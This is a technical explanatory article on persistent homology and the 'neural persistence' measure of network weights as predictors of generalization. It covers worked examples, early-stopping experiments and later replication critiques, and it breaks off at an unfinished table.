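# Neural persistence and persistent-homology measures of network weights as predictors of generalization

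## Generalization, persistent homology and the tests a weight summary must pass

Persistent homology is a method from computational topology for describing how the parts of a graph or a cloud of points join up as a threshold changes. Since the late 2010s researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks, particularly to their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron acts on another and that training adjusts. Much of this work tries to predict how well a trained network will do on new data, using only its weights or the path they took during training. Several proposed measures showed encouraging correlations with performance on new data, but later experiments traced some of these correlations to simpler quantities, such as the spread of the weights or the learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes).

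### Training error, test error and the gap

A classifier's training error is the share of its training examples that it labels wrongly. Its true risk is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. Nobody can compute the true risk without knowing the source, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. The generalization gap is the absolute difference between the true risk and the training error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, write it as |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|, where h is the trained classifier, L_D its true risk and L_S its error on the training sample S.

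A network can have a small generalization gap and still perform badly. Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, trained networks on pictures of clothing and reshuffled the labels at every epoch (one pass through the training data). The networks scored 10 percent on both their training targets and the test set, which is chance level for ten classes, so the gap was zero even though they had learned nothing. For this reason, studies of the gap usually compare networks that all fit their training data almost perfectly, since the gap is then nearly equal to the test error.

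Measuring the generalization gap requires held-out data that could otherwise be used for training. Early stopping, a standard way to end training, checks the loss on a validation set, which is kept separate from both the training and test sets. Training ends once that loss has failed to improve for a set number of epochs (the "patience"), ideally before the network starts to fit chance features of the training sample. The validation examples cannot be used to fit the weights, which is a real drawback when labelled data are scarce. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) proposed monitoring a topological summary of the weights instead, which would free those examples for training. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) calls such quantities complexity measures. They may depend on the trained model, the optimizer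 and the training data, but never on a validation set, and lower values should go with smaller gaps.

The number of weights in a neural network is a poor predictor of its generalization gap. Classical learning theory bounds the gap by the capacity of a class of functions, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data, and relates a network's capacity to its number of weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained one image-recognition architecture with 1,649,402 weights on a standard set of photographs, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both runs reached 100 percent training accuracy, but test accuracy was 85.75 percent with the true labels and 9.78 percent with the random ones. The gaps were therefore about 14 and 90 percentage points for the same number of weights.

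Parameter count is a poor predictor of generalization even when the networks compared differ in size. Jiang and colleagues found that it correlated slightly negatively with the generalization gap, meaning that larger networks tended to generalize better. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes a related pattern called double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as parameter count grows, and cautions that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these patterns are not paradoxical. On Wilson's account, generalization depends on which functions a network favours, and decades-old bounds already allow for this. They can give a strong guarantee for a very large network that fits its data and compresses to a small file.

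A topological summary of the weights starts without any such guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems attach to whole classes of models, and that no theorem ties a property of one trained model, low norm for instance, to good generalization. The case for a summary of a single network's weights therefore rests on experiments. (Work on training trajectories does have bounds to offer, though with conditions attached.)

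### Persistent homology on five points

Take five points in the plane: A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (4, 3), D at (0, 3) and E at (10, 3). The first four are the corners of a rectangle and E lies off to one side. The distances are:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 10.44 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6.71 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| E | 10.44 | 6.71 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

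The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t has an edge between any two points whose distance is at most t. It also contains every triangle whose three sides are present, every tetrahedron whose edges are all present, and so on in higher dimensions. As t increases from zero, edges and filled shapes are added but never removed, so the complexes form a nested sequence, called a filtration.

At t = 0 each of the five points is its own component. At t = 3 the edges BC and AD appear and two components disappear by merging into others, which leaves {B, C}, {A, D} and {E}. At t = 4 the edges AB and CD appear together. If we add AB first, it merges the two pairs, and CD then closes the loop A–B–C–D. The loop stays hollow until t = 5, when the diagonals appear and the triangles fill it. At t = 6 the edge CE connects E to the other points, leaving one component. The remaining edges form only triangles that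 fill at once.

A feature's birth is the threshold at which it appears, and its death is the threshold at which it disappears. The persistence diagram lists these (birth, death) pairs. In this example, H0, which records components, contains (0, 3), (0, 3), (0, 4), (0, 6) and one component that never dies. H1, which records loops, contains the single pair (4, 5). A feature's lifetime is its death minus its birth, and total persistence is the sum of the finite lifetimes. This is 16 for H0 and 1 for H1. By convention, long lifetimes count as structure and short ones as noise.

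The finite H0 lifetimes have a much older description. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the points without a cycle, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the edges from shortest to longest, keeping an edge if it joins two separate components and discarding it if it would close a cycle. The kept edges are exactly those at which a component dies. In the example they are BC, AD, AB and CE, of lengths 3, 3, 4 and 6. (CD could stand in for AB; the tree would differ but the list of lengths would not.)

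The resulting spanning tree is minimal because, when the algorithm keeps an edge, no shorter edge leads out of the component at either end. If another spanning tree lacks that edge, adding it creates a cycle, which must contain a second edge that leaves the same component and is at least as long. Replacing the second edge with the first keeps the tree connected and never increases its total length.

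A set of n points always gives n − 1 finite H0 lifetimes, which are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) state this match in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* and warn that tree edges and lifetimes differ by a factor of two under the related Čech construction.

Two properties of H0 matter for neural networks. First, it ignores most of the geometry. In this example it uses only four of the ten distances, and E could move anywhere that keeps its nearest neighbour 6 away without changing the H0 diagram. Second, it depends on scale. Doubling every coordinate doubles each lifetime, so total persistence rises from 16 to 32 although the shape is the same. A change in a network's total persistence may therefore mean only that its weights have grown.

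### What the points and edges stand for

Researchers have applied this machinery to three different objects, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

The weight graph of a layer has neurons as its vertices and connections as its edges. Rieck and colleagues rank the edges by absolute weight and add the strongest first, reasoning that a large weight means a large influence. With this ordering, H0 corresponds to a maximum spanning tree. Their measure, neural persistence, is a norm of the graph's H0 lifetimes.

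A layer can also be treated as a cloud of points, one for each neuron, with the neuron's incoming weights as coordinates. The filtration then uses distances between neurons, and two neurons that respond to the same inputs in the same way lie close together. Gogulapati studied such clouds, with 128 points in 784 dimensions for the first layer. H1 can be computed here, but a loop in the cloud is a ring of neurons whose weights change gradually from one neuron to the next, not a circuit through the network's connections.

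Each point in the training trajectory is a vector of all the network's weights at one training step. Tan and colleagues trained until convergence and then recorded 5,000 further steps. Learning theory motivates studying the trajectory. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) explain in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that a bound covering every possible setting of the weights is vacuous for large networks, since some settings merely memorize noise, but that training visits only a small, data-dependent part of the space. The bound can therefore use measures of the size of that part, including a fractal dimension that can be estimated from H0 lifetimes.

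### Claims and tests

A persistence measure is worth its extra computation only if it adds information about generalization beyond what simpler statistics provide, such as the variance, Euclidean norm, singular values and effective rank of the weights. The variance is the weights' average squared deviation from their mean, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Effective rank condenses the singular values into one number, roughly how many of those directions matter.

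Papers in this area often conflate three claims of different strength. The weakest is that a measure changes as the network learns. Almost anything computed from the weights does that, and some quantities keep changing after learning has effectively ended. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tracked the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. After the network reached 100 percent training accuracy, the norm kept rising under one common optimizer and slowly fell under another, though generalization was similar in both cases. A stronger claim is that the measure ranks trained networks by their generalization gap. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes that earlier work typically used topological quantities to describe networks and rarely used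 them as quantitative predictors. The strongest claim is that the measure provides information about the function the network computes, beyond what the training settings and measures that are easier to compute already provide.

Rank correlation tests whether a measure ranks networks by their generalization gap. To compute Kendall's coefficient τ, compare every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller gap. τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten networks make 45 pairs, so 36 agreements and 9 disagreements give τ = 0.6. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and independence gives a value near 0. Spearman's coefficient is also common and is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.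 *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses a closely related measure that counts how often networks violate the expected ordering of gaps.

Jiang and colleagues applied τ to more than 40 measures in experiments on over 10,000 trained networks. They stopped training at a common value of the training loss, because otherwise that loss alone would help to predict the generalization gap. The Euclidean norm of the weights was nearly useless as a predictor, scoring 0.073. Sharpness measures, which describe how fast the training loss rises under small changes to the weights, did best among the main families, and the strongest variant scored 0.484.

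A measure can have a high τ merely because of a confounder, such as a training setting that affects both the measure and the gap. For example, a measure that only detected how many layers a network has would have scored 0.362 in the same experiments, because depth itself affects the gap. Conditioning on the training settings addresses this problem. One method compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the resulting coefficients, which lowers the depth detector's score to 0.11. Partial correlation, which Tan and colleagues use, removes from both the measure and the gap whatever the learning rate predicts, then correlates the remainders. Conditional mutual information tests whether the measure provides any information about the gap once the setting is known. None of these methods proves causation, because a setting that nobody varied or recorded may still affect both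 the measure and the gap.

A null model can test which properties of the weights the measure responds to. In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled the entries of trained weight matrices, which destroys the learned arrangement but preserves the set of values, and therefore their variance and norm. If the measure hardly changes, it depends on the set of values rather than their arrangement. A change in the measure is less conclusive, because shuffling generally alters the singular values too, and the measure may only reflect those.

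The reverse test changes the weights without changing the network's function. Many networks use rectified linear units, neurons that output their summed input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If you multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the sum) by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still gives the same answer to every input. But the neuron's point in the cloud is then ten times as far from the origin, which usually changes the spanning tree. Scaling every neuron's weight vector to unit length only partly fixes this, as Gogulapati notes, because dividing the outgoing weights also changes the weight vectors of the next layer. Zhang and Louis proved that a similar thing can happen throughout training. For networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of their weights, they matched two training schedules that yield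 the same predictor at every step, while measures sensitive to weight magnitude grow by orders of magnitude in one of them.

A measure that fails this test may still rank networks trained with the same recipe, since ordinary training does not rescale neurons arbitrarily. But the ranking may not hold under a different optimizer or learning rate.

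## Neural persistence: definition, calculation and first experiments

Much of the later work on weight graphs either builds on neural persistence or criticises it. Rieck and colleagues proposed the measure in a 2018 preprint and presented it at a conference in 2019. They wanted to describe a network's complexity from its weights alone, and they held that a meaningful measure should increase while a network learns, which is a weak requirement. In their experiments they also tested whether the measure separates good networks from bad ones, and whether it can replace a validation set in deciding when to stop training.

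### From a weight matrix to a number

Take the absolute value of every connection weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the whole network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Then treat each layer separately. The vertices of its graph are the neurons on both sides of the weight matrix, and all of them are present from the start, at threshold 1. As the threshold falls towards 0, each edge enters when the threshold reaches its weight. An edge of weight w that joins two separate components ends one of them, and since every component was born at 1, the lifetime is 1 − w. The neural persistence of the layer is the p-norm of the lifetimes:

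NP = (Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p)

The sum runs over the edges of the layer's maximum spanning tree. With p = 2, the formula gives the square root of the sum of the squared lifetimes.

An example layer has two neurons on one side (R1 and R2), three on the other (C1, C2 and C3), and a weight matrix with rows (1.0, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.9, 0.3). The largest weight is already 1, so the weights need no rescaling.

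| Weight | Edge | Effect | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | R1–C1 | joins R1 and C1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | R2–C2 | joins R2 and C2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | R1–C3 | adds C3 to {R1, C1} | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | R2–C1 | joins the two groups | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | R2–C3 | closes a loop | none |
| 0.2 | R1–C2 | closes a loop | none |

The maximum spanning tree therefore has weights 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the squared lifetimes add up to 0.42. One component never merges into another. The general definition does not specify how to count it, but in their procedure for convolutional layers Rieck and colleagues treat it as dying at 0, with lifetime 1, and Girrbach and colleagues include the extra 1 in their formula. The sum is then 1.42 and the neural persistence is √1.42, or about 1.192. Dividing by the square root of one less than the number of neurons, which is 2 here, gives a normalised value of 0.596.

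Leaving out the surviving component would give 0.324 instead. The difference is this large only because the matrix is tiny. A classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs has 793 tree edges, and the surviving component adds just one more term.

A strong tree edge has a short lifetime, so neural persistence is high when most tree edges are weak compared with the largest weight in the network. The extreme case is a layer with one edge of weight 1 and all others at 0. Only the weights of the tree edges enter the result. Between two layers of 650 neurons, these are 1,299 of the 422,500 weights, or about 0.3 percent. Changing the sign of a weight, for example from 0.5 to −0.5, does not change the measure, although it changes what the network computes. The formula also leaves out biases and activation functions.

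The arrangement of the weights affects neural persistence only by determining which edges form loops. If the four largest weights in the example formed a loop, the tree would have to use the edge of weight 0.3 instead of the edge of weight 0.5, and the normalised value would rise to 0.644. Every other arrangement of the same six weights gives 0.596.

### Bounds, normalisation and cost

Rieck and colleagues proved two sets of bounds. The first places the neural persistence of a layer with N neurons between 0 and (max − min)(N − 1)^(1/p), where max and min are the layer's largest and smallest rescaled weights. In their proof, a layer reaches the upper bound when one edge has the largest weight and every other edge has the smallest. The second set requires only a sorted list of the weights. Replacing the tree weights in the formula with the N largest weights in the layer gives a lower bound,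 and using the N smallest gives an upper bound. For the example, these bounds are 0.954 and 1.245, and the true value is 1.192. In practice the lower bound is closer, because trained layers have many small weights and few large ones.

The upper bound (max − min)(N − 1)^(1/p) is also meant to serve as the divisor that makes layers of different sizes comparable, but published versions of this divisor differ. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, keep the factor (max − min), which is 0.8 in the example and would raise the normalised value from 0.596 to 0.745. Girrbach and colleagues divide by (N − 1)^(1/p) alone.

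Leaving the range out of the divisor seems the better reading, because the proof of the bound has neurons enter at the layer's largest weight, whereas the definition has them enter at 1. If a layer's rescaled weights all lie between 0.1 and 0.2, every lifetime is at least 0.8 and the range is 0.1, so dividing by the range would give a normalised value of at least 8, when it should be at most 1.

Even the simpler divisor does not make layers fully comparable. Girrbach and colleagues drew random matrices of different sizes from the same distribution and found that the normalised value falls as the matrix grows. This happens because a neuron with more connections is more likely to have a weight near the maximum, and larger weights produce shorter lifetimes.

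Multiplying all the weights in a network by the same constant does not change neural persistence, because dividing by the largest weight cancels the constant. But this division also makes every layer's value depend on the network's largest weight, which may be in another layer. If another layer contains a weight ten times as large as any in the example, the six entries shrink to a tenth of their size, the lifetimes become 0.9, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.95, and the normalised value rises from 0.596 to 1.05. It can slightly exceed 1 because the divisor assumes that the layer contains the network's largest weight. Rescaling a single rectified linear unit elsewhere in the network can cause this increase without changing the network's function.

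Rieck and colleagues calculate a whole network's neural persistence as the mean of its layers' normalised values. Each layer counts equally, so in a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 650 neurons each, the last matrix, with 6,500 weights, counts as much as the first, with 509,600.

The calculation is fast. Sorting n weights takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, and finding the merges takes about n·α(n) steps, where α grows so slowly that it is practically constant. Neural persistence tracks components and not loops partly because of this speed, and partly because component lifetimes are easy to interpret as a record of how the neurons cluster at each weight threshold.

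### Trained, diverged and random perceptrons

The first experiment used perceptrons, networks with a single weight matrix, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Rieck and colleagues compared four groups of 100 matrices each: perceptrons that had trained properly, perceptrons whose training had diverged because of badly chosen settings, random matrices drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and random matrices drawn uniformly from a range. The trained perceptrons were clearly distinct from the other three groups, and Ballester and colleagues report that their neural persistence was consistently higher than that of the badly trained ones. The diverged perceptrons resembled the Gaussian matrices. The uniform matrices scored much lower than the Gaussian ones, which follows from the definition, because when all sizes of weight are equally common, nearly every neuron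 has some connection close to the maximum.

A companion experiment compared well-trained perceptrons with deliberately badly trained ones. Perceptrons trained with a learning rate of 0.5 reached about 91 percent test accuracy. Those trained with a learning rate of 0.00001 never converged properly, and their accuracies ranged from 38 to 65 percent. Neural persistence separated the two groups, while the clustering coefficient, a traditional measure from graph theory, did not. The clustering coefficient is a weak baseline here because in its usual form it counts triangles, and a graph whose edges run only between two layers has none.

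Both experiments show that neural persistence can detect whether a perceptron has learned at all, but the contrasts are extreme. A learning rate 50,000 times smaller leaves the weights close to their starting values, so many simple statistics would probably separate the groups as well. Predicting generalization requires telling apart networks that have all learned their training data, which is much harder.

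### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout and batch normalization are common training techniques that often improve performance on new data. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. Batch normalization rescales the signals within a layer to a standard mean and spread, using the current batch of examples. Rieck and colleagues trained 50 networks with neither technique, 50 with batch normalization and 50 with dropout of half the neurons. Each network had two hidden layers of 650 neurons and was trained on MNIST for 40 epochs. Both techniques raised the mean normalised neural persistence, dropout more than batch normalization, and test accuracy followed the same trend.

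They attributed the dropout result to redundancy. Dropout trains parts of the network more or less independently, somewhat like an ensemble of smaller networks, and they expected this to leave a different structure in the weights. They did not test this explanation, but concluded that methods that increase neural persistence during training might be worth pursuing for a fixed architecture. Ballester and colleagues stated the implication more strongly in their survey, suggesting that higher neural persistence goes with better generalization when the architecture is fixed.

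Three groups of networks on one data set are weak evidence for that. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 networks per setting and found the same separation on MNIST. They found no clear separation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as the MNIST digits, and they consider the original result an artifact of MNIST.

### High values without high accuracy

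In the most informative experiment in the 2019 paper, reported in its appendix, Rieck and colleagues tested whether high neural persistence goes with high accuracy in deeper networks as well as in perceptrons. They used networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons on Fashion-MNIST and initialized them in two ways. Some started with Xavier initialization, a standard method that draws small random weights scaled to the size of the layer. Their mean normalised neural persistence was about 0.38 before training. The others started with weights from a strongly skewed beta distribution (parameters 0.005 and 0.5), which makes nearly all weights tiny and a few large. This pattern produces high neural persistence, and these networks scored about 0.90 before training.

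Both kinds of untrained network classified at chance level, with accuracies of 0.10 and 0.09. After training, both kinds reached similar accuracies, and starting with high neural persistence brought no clear advantage. Neural persistence still varied after training, but it did not correlate with validation accuracy in either group. Among the networks that started with high neural persistence and finished with values between 0.90 and 0.95, accuracy ranged from 0.098 to 0.863.

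This is direct evidence against treating the level of neural persistence as a sign of quality, even among networks with the same architecture, as these all were. The authors concluded that in deeper networks the measure reflects structural properties that come from the training procedure, the initialization and other factors. The correlation was missing under the standard initialization as well as the artificially skewed one, so the skewed starting weights alone don't explain its absence.

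The level of neural persistence also depends on the data and the architecture. The same researchers trained one architecture 100 times on MNIST and 100 times on Fashion-MNIST. The final values had similarly shaped distributions, but one was shifted relative to the other. As the researchers added hidden layers of 20 neurons to a network, the values varied more from run to run up to a certain depth, and less beyond it. A value such as 0.6 therefore has no fixed meaning across tasks or depths.

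None of these experiments measured the generalization gap. The authors report validation or test accuracy, and a network stuck at chance can have poor accuracy but a gap near zero. The negative result therefore leaves open whether neural persistence ranks networks by their gap once they have all fitted the training data, though nothing in the paper shows that it does.

### Stopping when the measure stops rising

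Because the level of neural persistence was uninformative, Rieck and colleagues turned to how it changes during training. The architecture, data and starting point are fixed within a training run, so any offset they add to the measure stays the same. If neural persistence rises while the network learns, a plateau may indicate that learning is finished. Detecting a plateau is a much less demanding use of the measure than ranking different networks.

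Their stopping rule is the standard patience rule with mean normalised neural persistence in place of validation loss, so training stops when the measure no longer reaches new highs. Monitoring begins only after a burn-in period. They required no minimum increase, because a fixed minimum could favour either neural persistence or validation loss, depending on their scales.

For the main test on Fashion-MNIST, they ran the same training 100 times and recorded neural persistence and validation loss every quarter of an epoch. They then worked out when early stopping based on each measure would have ended training under 625 combinations of burn-in and patience, and compared the median stopping epoch and median test accuracy. On average, neural persistence stopped training 0.53 epochs earlier than validation loss and lowered test accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. With burn-in periods of at most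 8 epochs, it stopped 0.62 epochs earlier and lowered accuracy by 0.06 points. It also triggered a stop under more of the combinations than validation loss did, though under some combinations it did so in fewer runs.

The table gives the average differences that Rieck and colleagues report for four data sets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and IMDB contains film reviews. A negative number in the second column means that training stopped earlier when the stopping criterion was neural persistence than when it was validation loss.

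| Data set | Difference in stopping epoch | Difference in test accuracy (points) | Final test accuracy without early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.53 | −0.08 | 86.72 |
| MNIST | +0.17 | −0.06 | 96.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.33 | −1.13 | 52.19 |
| IMDB | −1.68 | +0.07 | 87.35 |

The two rules had nearly the same accuracy on three of the four data sets. This is a modest result, because accuracy often changes little late in training, so many stopping points can be about equally good. Some individual settings also did much worse than the average. On IMDB, using no burn-in and the shortest patience lowered accuracy by 21 points. The evidence is weaker for IMDB and CIFAR-10, which had 5 and 10 runs respectively, compared with 100 for the other data sets.

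Among the fully connected networks, early stopping based on neural persistence failed most clearly on CIFAR-10. Some combinations of burn-in and patience gained almost 10 points over stopping on validation loss, while others trained up to 15 epochs longer, out of 80. The networks did not converge reliably, and in some runs neural persistence rose slowly without a clear maximum, so the rule had no plateau to detect. Rieck and colleagues suspect that the criterion is unreliable whenever the architecture cannot learn the data set. A practitioner without validation data may have no easy way to notice this.

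### The weight norm as a control

Since the bounds from sorted weights enclose neural persistence between two norms, Rieck and colleagues tried replacing it with the p-norm of all the network's weights, which is simpler because it needs no spanning tree. The p-norm never triggered the stopping rule. They took this as a sign that neural persistence captures information that is otherwise hidden among all the weights.

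The control rules out only one simple statistic, the norm, under one stopping rule. That rule stops training when a quantity no longer reaches new highs, so a norm that keeps growing never triggers it. Norms can keep growing long after a network has fitted its data, as Zhang and Louis observed for the path norm. The control does not test statistics of the rescaled weights, and Girrbach and colleagues later found that the variance of these weights works about as well as neural persistence for early stopping.

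### Small data sets and wrong labels

In the main comparison both rules used the same training data, so neural persistence gained nothing from not needing a validation set. Rieck and colleagues tested that advantage separately, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with networks of three hidden layers (500, 500 and 200 neurons). They either cut the training set down or shuffled a share of its labels, and compared five ways of stopping:

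- at the best test accuracy, which is impossible in practice but shows what a perfect rule would achieve
- at a fixed time, directly after the burn-in period
- by patience on neural persistence
- by patience on training loss
- by patience on validation loss

Every method except validation loss could also train on the 20 percent of examples otherwise reserved for validation. The results are averages over 10 runs.

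When the network was trained on only a fraction of the data, early stopping based on neural persistence ended training later and gave slightly better test accuracy than stopping based on training or validation loss. The authors attribute this to the extra training, since an epoch on a small data set contains fewer updates and the loss-based rules stopped before the network had seen enough examples. When most labels were shuffled, the validation loss rule triggered late or not at all, so the network overfitted and lost test accuracy, whereas the stopping time under neural persistence stayed stable.

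Training loss is the more informative comparison because it also needs no validation set. Except on the smallest data sets, it reached similar accuracy to neural persistence, with shorter training on average. The authors advise against it because its stability depends on the batch size. Still, much of the benefit in this experiment seems to come from having more training data and stopping later, and any rule that needs no validation set could also use the extra data.

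### Convolutional layers

The definition assumes a layer in which every input neuron connects to every output neuron and each connection has its own weight. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides across the input, so all output neurons share the same few weights. Rieck and colleagues adapted the measure by writing each filter as a large, mostly empty weight matrix, calculating its neural persistence and averaging over the filters.

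Weight sharing makes most of the calculation redundant. Each filter value appears once for every output neuron, so the largest few values account for nearly all the merges, and a formula can approximate the result. The formula cut the time per filter from 8.77 seconds to 0.00038 seconds. The test network had 2,080 filters, so the full calculation would have taken about five hours at every evaluation.

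The redundancy may also explain why neural persistence was of little use here. In 100 runs on Fashion-MNIST, the network reached 91.73 percent accuracy when it trained to the end, and stopping by the neural persistence of a convolutional layer lowered accuracy by up to 4 percentage points. No combination of burn-in and patience both stopped training early and improved accuracy. Using the other convolutional layer, or both together, did not help, and a few runs with the exact calculation gave the same result as the approximation. The authors concluded that convolutional layers would need a different approach.

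### Attempts to repeat the early-stopping result

Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the early-stopping results, even after contacting the original authors, following their suggestions and using their code to calculate neural persistence. In their own experiments, with up to 40 epochs of training, the neural persistence criterion ended training later than the validation criterion on Fashion-MNIST (by 0.68 epochs) and MNIST (by 1.76), but 0.91 epochs earlier on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. Test accuracy was slightly higher with neural persistence on all three datasets, by 0.03 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.19 points on EMNIST.

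They suspect that the trained networks differed, for example in their training settings. The learning rate may be one such difference. Girrbach and colleagues report using the original settings, with a learning rate of 0.003, but the original paper lists 0.0003 for its deeper networks. One of the figures could be a misprint. If both are right, a tenfold difference in learning rate was enough to change whether the rule stops training before or after early stopping on validation loss would.

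In both sets of experiments, the rule reduces accuracy very little on these simple data sets. The results differ on when the rule stops training, and stopping early was supposed to save training time.

Later work on stopping without a validation set has also moved away from analyzing the weights. In *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025) build a graph from the correlations between neurons' activations on the training data, and stop training once the change in the graph's persistent homology from one epoch to the next stops shrinking. They report accuracy comparable to or better than with validation-based stopping, particularly when training data are scarce. Their method requires running the training data through the network, which neural persistence was designed to avoid.

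## Does neural persistence say more than the variance of the weights?

Girrbach and colleagues failed to replicate the early-stopping result as part of a wider analysis of which properties of a weight matrix determine its neural persistence. They identified the variance of the weights and how concentrated the large weights are in a few rows or columns. In the deep networks they trained, this concentration mattered only in the first layer, and neural persistence in the later layers was nearly equivalent to the variance.

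In their analysis, "weight" means the absolute value of a raw weight divided by the largest absolute weight in the network, as in the definition of neural persistence. The variance of these rescaled weights differs from the variance of the raw weights, which matters later.

### Each neuron's strongest connection

Each row of a layer's weight matrix holds the connections of a neuron on one side of the layer, and each column holds those of a neuron on the other side. A neuron's strongest connection always belongs to the maximum spanning tree. Edges are added from strongest to weakest, so the neuron is a component by itself until this connection is added. The connection then joins two components, which makes it part of the tree.

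The tree therefore contains every row maximum and every column maximum. In the earlier example, with rows (1.0, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.9, 0.3), these maxima are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, which are three of the four tree weights. The fourth, 0.5, only connects the two groups formed by the other three.

Girrbach and colleagues use this fact to bound neural persistence from above. They keep the lifetimes of the row and column maxima and assign the remaining tree edges a weight of 0, which gives them the maximum lifetime of 1. With p = 2 and the surviving component included, the bound for the example is √(0 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 1 + 1), or about 1.473.

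For the lower bound, choose any neuron as the root of the tree and assign to every other neuron the tree edge that reaches it from the root's direction. That edge cannot be stronger than the neuron's strongest connection, m, so its lifetime is at least 1 − m. The root is matched with the surviving component, whose lifetime of 1 is also at least 1 − m. Adding up over all the neurons gives

NP ≥ (Σ (1 − m)^p)^(1/p)

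In the example, the row maxima are 1.0 and 0.9 and the column maxima are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, so the bound is √0.18, or about 0.424. The true value is 1.192.

These bounds are not always tighter than the earlier ones from sorted weights, although the paper presents them as tighter. In the example, the sorted weights gave bounds of 0.954 and 1.245, a much narrower range. The new bounds do better on matrices of realistic size. On 10,000 random matrices with between 50 and 500 rows and columns, the lower bound was off by 1.04 percent on average and the upper bound by 13.18 percent. The new bounds are mainly useful for explaining neural persistence, which depends mostly on the strength of each neuron's strongest connection and is high when many neurons have no strong connection.

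### Variance and concentration

A layer can have high neural persistence if nearly all its weights are small compared with the largest weight in the network. The variance of the rescaled weights is then low, so low variance usually goes with high neural persistence. But if every weight in a layer equalled the network's maximum, the variance would be zero and neural persistence would be close to its minimum, because all the tree edges would have lifetime 0.

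Girrbach and colleagues fitted four families of distributions to about 5,000 trained weight matrices and found that the weights were strongly skewed, with many values near zero and few large ones. In later layers, a truncated Pareto distribution usually fitted best. A single parameter controls the shape of this distribution, so the mean, the variance and the typical row maximum all change together. If a layer's weights resemble independent draws from such a distribution, their variance and the layer's size are almost enough to predict its neural persistence.

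Neural persistence can also rise while the variance stays the same, if the large weights are concentrated in a few rows or columns and the other neurons have none. Rearranging the six weights of the example into the rows (1.0, 0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) puts the two smallest weights in the third column, and the four largest form a loop. This loop is the only arrangement that raises the normalised value, from 0.596 to 0.644, and it leaves the variance and the norm unchanged.

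The rearrangement changes the singular values from about 1.46 and 0.64 to about 1.60 and 0.03. The two rows are now almost multiples of each other, so the matrix is nearly rank one. Neural persistence is therefore sensitive to something that variance does not measure, but other easily computed statistics might detect it too.

Girrbach and colleagues generated square matrices with 50, 100 or 250 rows and varied the variance of the entries and the concentration of large values separately. They controlled concentration by sorting the entries so that large values gathered in the bottom rows, and they added noise to vary how complete the sorting was. A linear regression on the logarithm of the variance and a measure of sortedness explained about 89 percent of the variation in neural persistence at each matrix size.

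### Shuffling the weights of trained networks

To test whether training produces such concentration, the researchers trained networks of 24 architectures, which combined two, three or four weight matrices, hidden layers of 50, 100, 250 or 650 neurons, and one of two activation functions. They trained each architecture 20 times on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, for a total of 1,440 networks, and added 20 linear classifiers (perceptrons) per data set. Then they shuffled the entries of each matrix and recalculated its neural persistence.

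Shuffling the weights of the linear classifiers changed neural persistence substantially on all three data sets, whereas retraining from different random starting weights typically changed it by less than 0.02. Shuffling had the smallest effect on Fashion-MNIST. Each weight in a linear classifier connects one pixel to one class, so large weights collect at informative pixels. The researchers suggest that the useful information covers more of the picture for clothes than for digits or letters. If so, the structure that neural persistence detects here partly reflects where in the frame the images differ.

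In the deep networks, by contrast, shuffling a layer beyond the first mostly changed its neural persistence by less than 0.02, about as much as retraining does. The researchers also ran 216 Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests at the 0.05 level, one for each layer of each architecture on each data set. This test checks whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution.

| Layers tested | Number of tests | Tests that found a difference after shuffling |
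|---|---|---|
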